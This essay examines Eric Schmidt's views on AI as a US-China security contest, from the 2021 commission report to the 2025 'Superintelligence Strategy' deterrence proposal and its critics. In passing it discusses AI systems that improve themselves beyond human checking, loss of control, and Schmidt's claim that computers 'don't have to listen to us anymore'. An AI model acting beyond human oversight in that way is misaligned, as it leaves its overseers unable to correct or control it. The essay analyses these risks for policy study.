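# Eric Schmidt on AI as a National-Security Contest and on Deterring Superintelligence

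## The 2021 commission report and the books with Henry Kissinger

Eric Schmidt is an American computer scientist and businessman who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. He was then executive chairman, first of Google and later of its parent company Alphabet, until January 2018. He has since become one of the best-connected advocates of the view that artificial intelligence is a contest between states, especially the United States and China.

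Governments listen to Schmidt partly because of his time at Google and partly because of his advisory posts in Washington. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). A 2018 defense bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). When the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private body that he funds and chairs, to carry on its work. The project's ambitions are clear in its *Vision for Competitiveness* (2023), which takes its structure from NSC-68, the 1950 government paper that set out the strategy of containing the Soviet Union.

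Several terms recur in Schmidt's writing on AI and national security. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect a response that would cancel or outweigh the gain. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Chip export controls are government limits on foreign sales of advanced AI chips or the machines that make them.

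The commission cared a great deal about chips and very little about AGI. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the part of the report that turns its advice into draft instructions for government, lists "more general AI" last among eleven research priorities. Schmidt's public concern with superintelligence came later.

### The final report

The commission published its final report in March 2021. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) put its length at about 750 pages. Fifteen commissioners put their names to the report, so its claims are joint ones. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google among them, along with people from government and research. The opening letter, which Schmidt signed with the vice chair, former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, is the part closest to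 Schmidt's own voice.

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They said that the government had only a few small AI programs and too few people who could buy or build such systems, and that the country no longer made the most advanced chips. A single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of them. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* described a Pentagon that was attempting a turn to AI "without urgency" and still thought of war as a clash of massed forces and large platforms. The commissioners argued that human operators could not match the speed of cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks run by machines unless they had machines of their own.

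The commission saw China as the main competitor because it had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* conceded that the United States was still ahead on the leading indexes of AI progress, but said that the gap was closing quickly. The same chapter said that China's research papers, start-ups and telecoms networks would be no security concern in themselves, but were one because "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests" led the country. The case therefore rests on two independent judgments about how fast China was catching up and what its government would do with its AI advances.

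The commission asked Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year, from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Reaching that target takes five doublings, so the first would have to come in the 2022 budget. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) reported that the commission also wanted Pentagon AI research spending to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025. The two targets add up to $40 billion, the sum described in the report's opening letter as "a modest down payment". The commission also proposed a National Technology Foundation, a sister agency to the National Science Foundation, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year.

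Congress did nothing on that scale. The think tank CSIS put non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against the $16 billion that the commission's schedule required for that year. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* compares this with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024, and argues that private money does not replace public money because firms underinvest in early-stage work whose benefits they cannot capture. Schmidt's own project, SCSP (2024), also complained that federal spending was far below the $32 billion target. In place of a new foundation, the National Science Foundation gained a technology directorate in 2022.

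The commission got most of what it wanted on chip manufacturing. Its goal was for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to have several domestic sources of production. Schmidt and Work put the necessary federal investment and incentives at "perhaps $35 billion", and the commission's full report recommended a 40 percent tax credit for chip plants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and, according to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024), a 25 percent credit. A 2025 law raised the credit to 35 percent. The commission was not solely responsible, because Congress had authorized the subsidy program in January 2021, two months before the final report came out.

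**Export controls.** The chip controls that now dominate US policy toward Chinese AI come partly from the commission's chapter on protecting technology. The commission reasoned that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already everywhere. Controls on hardware had a better chance because a few firms in a few allied countries made the machines needed to produce advanced chips. China was the world's largest importer of those machines and had none of the leading makers. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* therefore urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a shared presumption of refusing licenses to export two kinds of lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, to China: the newest type, extreme ultraviolet, and the older argon fluoride immersion type. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* said that, besides keeping sensitive goods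 from those who might misuse them, controls should slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries.

The commission was cautious about restricting the chips themselves, warning that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors could hurt American firms enough to leave the country worse off. It asked only that sellers of high-end AI chips certify that the chips would not be used for human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to China every quarter.

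The government's policy was stricter than this advice on chips and looser on equipment. In September 2022, at a summit hosted by Schmidt's project, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. CSIS (2025) describes this as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy, and notes that the department widened the rules in October 2023 after Nvidia had gone on selling slightly slower chips. American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that the 2022 rules still let Chinese chipmakers buy immersion tools, the older of the two types of equipment the commission had named. The newest type was already out of China's reach because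 the first Trump administration had worked with the Dutch government to block it in 2019, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). The commission's distinctive contribution was therefore its advice on the older machines and on three-country alignment, and the rules stayed weakest on the older machines.

Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled people the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts in science and engineering over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion. It also proposed a green card for every foreign student who earned a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer and passed a security check, and it would have doubled employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year. Part of the aim was to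 draw talent away from China. The commission also wanted a Digital Service Academy to train officials and a civilian reserve of technologists. The immigration proposals were not enacted. The number of employment-based green cards was still 140,000 a year in 2025, according to Neufeld's *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (2025), and most went to workers' spouses and children.

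In its 2021 report, the commission called for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. By this it meant that troops would have basic digital skills and the networks and software to use AI throughout training and operations. The commission did not set a standard for judging whether the 2025 target had been met, and left the Pentagon to set its own performance goals by the end of 2021.

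### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that states had held talks since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Even with one, it said, nobody could check compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside other countries' weapons. It also argued that Russia and China would probably sign the treaty and ignore it, leaving the burden on states that keep their word.

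The report relied on human authorization and the Pentagon's existing review procedures instead of a ban. A person must authorize an attack on a target or group of targets, but the remaining steps can then run by themselves, with more frequent human checks in a city than under the sea. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this confidence with the view, common among arms control and human rights groups, that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected that the user of a weapon that selects and strikes by itself does not choose a specific target. It added that the commission worried at length that unpredictable systems might escalate a war, but said too little about what the same unpredictability means for civilians nearby. This criticism seems right, because human authorization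 is a strong safeguard when a person has picked out a particular ship but a much weaker one when the person has approved a category of objects in an area.

The commission was stricter about nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize their use, to write this into the next Nuclear Posture Review, and to press Russia and China for the same promise. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought them worth having, because a state that feels confident its rivals are not automating their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. They said the United States should shame Russia and China if they refused. Few of the commission's proposals came closer to being fulfilled. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping jointly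 affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The charge of feeding a race

Critics of the race story argue that warnings of this kind help to produce the contest they describe. In their view, each government takes the other's plans as proof of hostile intent and responds with spending and restrictions, which the other government then takes as proof in turn. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised this worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), before the commission began work. They argued that talk of a race could by itself push developers to skimp on safety and make cooperation look naive, whether or not anyone was racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and others returned to the subject in April 2026 in *When the Chips Are Down*, which examines the part technology figures have played in the race story. Such critics can find plenty to quote in the commission's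 report, where the commission writes of winning throughout, claims that AI confers "significant first-mover advantages", and recommends deliberately slowing a rival's industry.

The commission never answered the objection directly. It came closest in the letter, which advised readers to "embrace the AI competition" because competition speeds up innovation, and expressed the hope that partners would race together toward things like vaccines. The commission gave a better answer in the details of the report. It rejected a general break with China and called for "targeted disentanglement" in a few sectors. It wanted research ties to continue, and cited an essay that Schmidt had published alone in 2020 on their value. It noted that 85 to 90 percent of China's top doctoral graduates from American universities stay in the United States. It also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing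 on emerging technology, and separate talks on how military AI might turn a crisis into a war.

The chronology also supports the commission. China's government announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, more than a year before Congress created the commission. The report did not create the rivalry, but it may have hardened it, because Washington adopted its advice unevenly. Controls on China arrived within 19 months, and those on chips were harsher than the commission had asked for. The two governments did not hold their first official meeting on AI until May 2024. The commission had described its program as interlocking and meant to be taken as a whole, but Washington left out much of its restraint.

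### *The Age of AI* and *Genesis*

Schmidt and Work open their letter with a dilemma from Henry Kissinger, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. Kissinger was secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and first became known in the 1950s for his work on nuclear strategy. Schmidt wrote two books with him. *The Age of AI* (2021), also written with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT, appeared eight months after the commission's report. *Genesis* (2024), with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, came out a year after Kissinger's death. Both books cover science, knowledge and human identity, with a smaller part on security. That part takes up the problem that nobody can inspect an algorithm the way one inspects a missile. The commission had treated this problem mainly as a reason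 to avoid treaties.

*The Age of AI* starts from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked, to the extent that it did, because each side knew roughly what the other could do. Missiles, bombers and submarines are large enough for satellites to photograph, and treaties can limit their numbers. Cyber weapons had already made capabilities harder to judge, since a state that reveals one lets its rivals patch the flaw it exploits. AI adds to the problem. It is software, so a rival can copy or steal it, and an update can change what it does without any visible sign. The same system may serve a hospital or an air force. And because a learning system can behave in ways its makers did not foresee, even its owner may not know how strong it is until it is used against a real enemy.

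The authors compare AI with nuclear technology and hunting rifles. Nuclear technology has civilian uses and enormous destructive power, but it needs an industrial base that governments can watch. A hunting rifle has civilian and military uses and spreads easily, but it cannot do damage on a strategic scale. AI, they argue, is the rare technology that has both civilian and military uses, spreads easily and could do great harm.

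Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, so it weakens when capabilities are hard to count. A government that cannot count its rival's capabilities may assume the worst and build against an imagined threat, as the United States did in the late 1950s over a "missile gap" that did not exist. It may also assume too little and blunder into a war. If machines also shorten the time for decisions, leaders have less chance to discover a mistake.

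*The Age of AI* mostly recommends the remedies of Cold War diplomacy. Rival leaders should talk regularly about the kinds of war they want to avoid. The leading AI powers should explain their doctrines and work out limits, and nuclear states should review their command and warning systems for new weaknesses. Governments should agree on ways to gain time in a crisis, and should consider how to stop military AI from spreading, if necessary through a nonproliferation effort backed by force. The book calls for more diplomacy than the commission did, but it faces the same difficulty. It argues persuasively that neither side could verify a limit on AI weapons, yet it recommends seeking limits. This problem would affect talks about doctrine or decision time less than caps on capability, because such talks are useful even between governments that distrust each other.

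Reviewing the book for *The American Prospect* in December 2021, Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman argued that it presents AI as a mysterious and unstoppable force when it is the product of a few companies with exceptional stores of data and computing power. They said talk of rivalry with China helps shield those companies from regulation. Their objection also bears on the security argument, because if a few firms with very large computing facilities make the most important systems, at least part of the capability can be seen and counted after all.

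*Genesis* extends the discussion from AI weapons to superintelligence. In the extract that *Foreign Affairs* published in November 2024, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie describe the run-up to the first superintelligence as a security dilemma, a situation in which each side's attempt to protect itself frightens the other into doing the same. They expect whoever is first to want to keep the lead and to assume that rivals would want the same. Short of war, the leader could use its AI to undermine competing programs. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while the engineers looked elsewhere for the fault. They treat such sabotage as a danger, but four months later Schmidt co-wrote a proposal to use the threat of it as a source of stability.

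*Genesis* offers less of an agenda for negotiating limits than the earlier book. It relies more on building human values into the machines, and on the possibility that an AI adviser free of fear and favoritism might help statesmen judge more soberly, provided that people keep responsibility for the use of force.

### Business interests

Schmidt has investments in several industries that his advice would expand. In October 2022, Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested directly in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, and that venture funds he backed had made dozens more AI investments in the same period. Schmidt also joined the 2021 funding round of Anthropic, now a leading AI developer. *Forbes* revealed in January 2024 that he was building a military drone company, and in July 2025 its successor, Swift Beat, agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones.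 He took a controlling stake in the rocket maker Relativity Space in March 2025 and became its chief executive. Later that year it became public that he had co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans large data centers in Texas. Ethics specialists told CNBC that someone who steers public money toward AI while buying into AI companies has a conflict of interest, and that the public should have been able to see Schmidt's holdings. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, and his spokesperson said he had fully complied with the disclosure requirements for commissioners.

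## The 2025 proposal to deter a race to superintelligence

Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The three make its claims jointly. Hendrycks is the lead author and has done much of the defending of the paper, while Schmidt has presented his own version of parts of the argument to general audiences.

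The 2021 commission asked how the United States could stay ahead of China. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers what China might do if the United States were about to gain a lead nobody could close. It argues that China would sabotage the American project, and that the United States would do the same if the roles were reversed. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive.

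### The approaches the authors reject

Some people in technology want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Under this approach, the government would not require tests for dangerous abilities, firms could sell chips to any buyer, including China, and developers could keep publishing the parameters of their best models. Supporters say that rules would slow American companies down and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the second claim is wrong, at least in biology, where someone with a new virus needs to succeed only once, while everyone else needs vaccines, hospitals and time.

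They also reject a voluntary halt, in which the major powers would stop development either immediately or once tests showed that a model could do something hazardous, such as break into computer networks. Armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to verify the halt, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue itself. They object to a halt that nobody enforces, but MAIM would itself amount to a halt on one kind of AI research, enforced by the threat of sabotage.

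The third approach is a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on that model to reach AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the government moving chips and leading researchers to a compound in the desert to gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting power over all its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported the paper's warning that this could backfire. Satellites would spot the site, missiles could reach it, and many of the scientists it needed would be Chinese nationals. China would also have years to decide how to respond, whereas Germany and Japan never had a chance to bomb Los Alamos.

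Much of this applies to private companies too. If an American company came close to superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have the same reasons for alarm, and they might doubt that Washington would leave the system in private hands.

### Why a rival would sabotage the leader

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence and China is behind. If the Americans keep control of the system, they gain the means to dominate China. If they lose control of it, it may endanger everyone, including the Chinese. Both outcomes are dangerous for China, so it has a reason to disable the project before the Americans finish it, whichever outcome is more likely. American leaders who foresee this have less reason to begin, since they would be spending enormous sums on something China would wreck.

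The case in which the Americans keep control depends on a strong claim about what superintelligence could do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that claim most fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay Schmidt did not sign. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make a rival's nuclear arsenal useless. They add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for instance.

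The rival must also be able to carry out its threat, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can. The leading projects need hardware costing billions of dollars, in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips has few alternatives if someone blocks it. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

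MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a state that launches its missiles expects missiles in return. Under MAIM, the rival moves first, as soon as it sees a project as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The leading state would mainly lose the project, and critics doubt that this is enough to deter anyone.

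Schmidt and his co-authors have said that they are describing an existing dynamic, not advocating attacks. Their March 2025 summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that states fearing for their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." A later version of the paper describes states threatening sabotage to deter rivals, which fits the theory better because a state whose threat works never has to attack. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the paper defends both the claim that MAIM is the default state of affairs and the claim that governments should try to make it more stable and more likely. Schmidt and his co-authors can fairly deny that they are calling for attacks, but they are recommending a system that works only if governments keep the means of attack ready.

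### Intelligence recursion

A lead of a few months would not normally let one country dominate another. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it could if the leader started an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without people, unlike today's research, in which AI only assists. In a recursion, a population of AIs designs the next generation of AI, which designs the one after it.

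Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a hypothetical example in which one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. On a simple count, the copies would provide the labor of a million researchers who never sleep.

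*Superintelligence Strategy* says that even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. It does not claim that progress would be a million times faster. The large discount makes sense because researchers also need experiments, which require chips and time that nobody can copy 10,000 times. The argument requires only that a small part of the extra labor turn into progress.

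Recursion raises both of the dangers that give a rival a motive to intervene. It could turn a small lead into a very large one, and it could produce new systems faster than people can check them, which makes a loss of control more likely. The proposal therefore treats recursion as the activity most worth deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which they think would give a rival enough time to intervene.

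### Six months behind

Schmidt gave his own version of the argument in a TED interview in April 2025, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. He described two competitors, one about to reach superintelligence and the other six months behind. Schmidt says the follower will never catch up, because the leader's rate of improvement is itself rising. Knowing this, the follower tries to steal the leader's code, then to place its own people inside, then to tamper with the leader's model. If all of that fails, it bombs the data center. Schmidt said that people in nuclear-armed countries were already discussing such scenarios, and that there were perhaps five years left to prepare. He repeated the scenario in a keynote in Washington that June, according to Fortune (2025).

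A hypothetical example shows why the gap matters so much in this scenario. It combines Schmidt's six months with the paper's tenfold speedup, and is not a forecast. Progress is measured in years at the ordinary pace. The leader starts half a year ahead and moves at ten times that pace, while the follower continues at the ordinary pace.

| Time since the speedup began | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
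|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 years | 0 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 months | 3 years | 0.25 years | 2.75 years |
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 10.5 years | 1 year | 9.5 years |

After six months, the follower reaches the point where the leader began its recursion, but by then the leader has made the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress.

Schmidt's claim that the follower can never catch up holds only if the leader uses its six months to stop the follower, or if the follower cannot start a recursion of its own. Otherwise, a follower that begins its own tenfold speedup at the six-month mark would cover those five years in another six months, and would still be only six months behind on the calendar. Factories and armies do not speed up tenfold because software does, so the leader's chance of stopping the follower in time depends largely on how quickly its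 government could turn better AI into weapons or other forms of power.

Schmidt usually explains the runaway lead by calling AI a network-effect business. In July 2025 he told the podcast Moonshots (2025) that AI is "a learning machine" and that in such businesses the advantage goes to whoever learns faster. The label does not quite fit, because a network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it, as with a telephone system. Schmidt is describing something closer to compound interest, with each gain in research ability going into the next round of research.

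Schmidt now thinks the six-month figure matches the actual gap. On October 22, 2026, he said China was about six months behind, according to China Daily (2026).

### The escalation ladder and the measures to keep it stable

The paper sets out an escalation ladder of hostile steps, from the mildest to the most severe. The steps are espionage, covert sabotage that the victim may mistake for an ordinary failure, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because the lower steps would be enough. Bombing is much more prominent in the story Schmidt tells audiences, because every other attempt in it fails.

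Most of the proposal's stabilizing measures aim to stop a limited attack from turning into a war. It calls for both sides to know the steps of escalation in advance, so that neither mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a wider assault. It also calls for companies to build their largest data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill as few people as possible.

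"Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for inspections. A government that sees a rival's huge data center only from the outside may not know whether it is running a public chatbot or using AI to develop more capable AI, and might attack the wrong data center. The paper suggests that AI systems could help with inspections, which might let a state confirm what a rival is doing without learning all its secrets. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give rivals a reason to let the inspectors in.

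"Superintelligence Strategy" also warns against hardened bunkers, because stability under MAIM requires each side to leave its most advanced AI projects open to attack. If a state began moving its project deep underground, its rival would see that it was about to lose the ability to intervene and would be tempted to strike while it still could. Protection had the opposite effect in the nuclear case, where submarines that could survive a first strike made such a strike pointless.

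This is in tension with the rest of the strategy, under which the same governments are supposed to guard their models closely against thieves and terrorists. It is hard to build a data center that keeps out criminals but remains open to sabotage by a foreign intelligence service. Both aims are possible only because a major power has far greater means than a criminal group, and that gap may shrink as capable AI hackers spread.

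### The rest of the strategy and its intended end

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, with licenses, records of each sale and chip features that help confirm location. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft and build in safeguards against misuse, and the paper would limit open-weight release of the most dangerous models. Its advice on competitiveness resembles the 2021 commission's: make more advanced chips at home because Taiwan is exposed, secure the supply of drones, and make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate. The paper also calls for laws to govern AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf.

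The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* envisions an eventual recursion that is supervised by several governments and slow enough for people to check the work as it proceeds. A state that fears imminent defeat may accept a high risk of losing control of its AI, but without that fear it can wait for better safety methods. Shared supervision also keeps any one state from gaining a monopoly.

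That ending requires verification. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt because such verification is lacking, but predicts that deterrence will give governments a motive to develop it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would never sign an agreement without a way to detect and stop violations, and that governments will not rush to develop such a method unless something pushes them. Their simplest version of MAIM requires no treaty, but the more stable versions require verification and enforcement.

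### Schmidt on self-improving AI

Before the paper appeared, Schmidt was already talking about machines that improve themselves, usually calling this "recursive self-improvement". In a Harvard talk quoted in *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that people are "okay" as long as the system "isn't busy learning on its own". In December 2024 he told ABC News that a computer told to learn everything and do everything would be at "a dangerous point", and that people should think seriously about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. Fortune (2024) reported the interview as a call for someone to stand ready to shut such systems down. He was then thinking of a shutdown by the machine's owner, but three months later he and his co-authors described how a foreign rival might do it.

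Schmidt has been inconsistent about whether self-improvement has begun. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him telling an event held by his Special Competitive Studies Project that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and "don't have to listen to us anymore". In a 2025 talk transcribed in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said that computers were writing 10 to 20 percent of the code in the research programs of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that the technical term for this was recursive self-improvement. Under the paper's definitions, that is AI-assisted research rather than a recursion.

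Schmidt later used the term more strictly. Brown and Rudavsky (2025) reported that at a Harvard Kennedy School forum in December 2025, he defined it as a system "learning on its own" and said "This is not true today." He expected it within four years and called for limits on autonomous learning. In March 2026 he said on Moonshots that it was "interesting and terrifying" but "not happening yet", and described a future in which a laboratory might run a million AI research agents.

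That summer, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter timetable. They expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, according to Bao Yilong (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said at the same conference that AI was still far from redesigning itself independently, though models already helped to design parts of other models.

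By late November 2026 Schmidt had apparently changed his mind. Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, reposted a message from X that quotes Schmidt saying that the gains from recursive self-improvement are "so shocking, I can't keep up with it" and that "It's occurring now, this month." The post omits where and when he spoke, and the quotations break off mid-sentence, so they are weak evidence for exactly what he meant.

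"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper Schmidt co-wrote, aims above all to deter fully autonomous AI research. If such research had already begun, rivals would have grounds for sabotage by the paper's reasoning. The public evidence points instead to a large speedup from AI assisting the research. Salvaggio describes a November 2026 report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had advanced in one year by as much as they would have in about two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. In the six-month scenario, doubling the old pace would widen the leader's lead from half a year of ordinary progress to one year, compared with five years if the pace increased tenfold.

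## Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, critics who shared its fear of a race argued that the threat of sabotage would not prevent one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND made this argument in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) in a personal capacity. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared the scheme with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

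Hendrycks and Khoja gave the fullest reply that September, without Schmidt. Schmidt himself appears not to have answered the critics in detail. He still repeated his six-month scenario in his Washington keynote of June 2025, after the first critiques had appeared.

The threat of sabotage can work only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack. The country in the lead must also believe the attack will come, and the attack must do enough damage to matter without starting a war worse than the danger it removes.

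### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under both MAD and MAIM, each side leaves something valuable open to attack and holds back because the other could destroy it. Governments know what a nuclear warhead does and can see missiles coming, but nobody knows exactly what an unfinished AI system will be able to do, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's apparent progress toward superintelligence |
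| How visible that is | Sensors detect the missiles | Spies and satellites give partial evidence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables or delays an AI project |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to sabotage |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. They think AI lacks four of them: a clear line, visible attacks, identifiable attackers, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under its owner's control.

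Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that it does not require identifying the saboteur, because a wrecked project is a loss no matter who wrecked it. They are right about both, but the problems of visibility and of where to draw the line remain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that MAIM reverses the nuclear logic. Cold War leaders held back because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being constantly ready to strike first.

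### Seeing a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways to misjudge a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and trigger an attack. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Spies can count chips and data centers, but that won't reveal a better algorithm. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

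Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, Abecassis points out, and a model can gain abilities after its main training, as engineers refine it and build tools around it. A foreign intelligence service has to judge a model's abilities from a distance.

The paper's remedy is inspection, which governments would accept to avoid sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and inspectors would be let in only after the threat had worked. To get them in, the government might have to threaten other targets, including ones unrelated to AI, which he compares to blackmail.

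Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into inspection later. They also say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but the RAND critics warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government committed to MAIM would have attacks ready and a reason to use them early, so it would have less time to discover a mistake.

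METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how hard the judgment is even with a developer's help. METR had access to internal data, but its estimate that the pace had doubled covered only well-specified tasks. Anthropic said it had redacted the key evidence because that evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

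METR was not writing about deterrence, but if an invited evaluator has this much difficulty, a foreign government that relies on satellites and published papers would have more. A government with a spy inside the company might do better, and Arnold thinks China has the easier task because security at American laboratories is so lax. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models. Visibility may therefore be best where it currently matters most for MAIM, in China's ability to monitor the leading American companies. It would get worse if those companies improved their security, which is part of the same strategy.

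### Knowing where the line is

Hendrycks has proposed one specific line, the start of an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react. Companies routinely use AI agents to write software, and those agents may be close to running AI research. A developer could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

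If governments set the threshold earlier, at models that could do AI research, they would be threatening to sabotage ordinary commercial products. Progress in AI tends to be general, so a model built to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher too.

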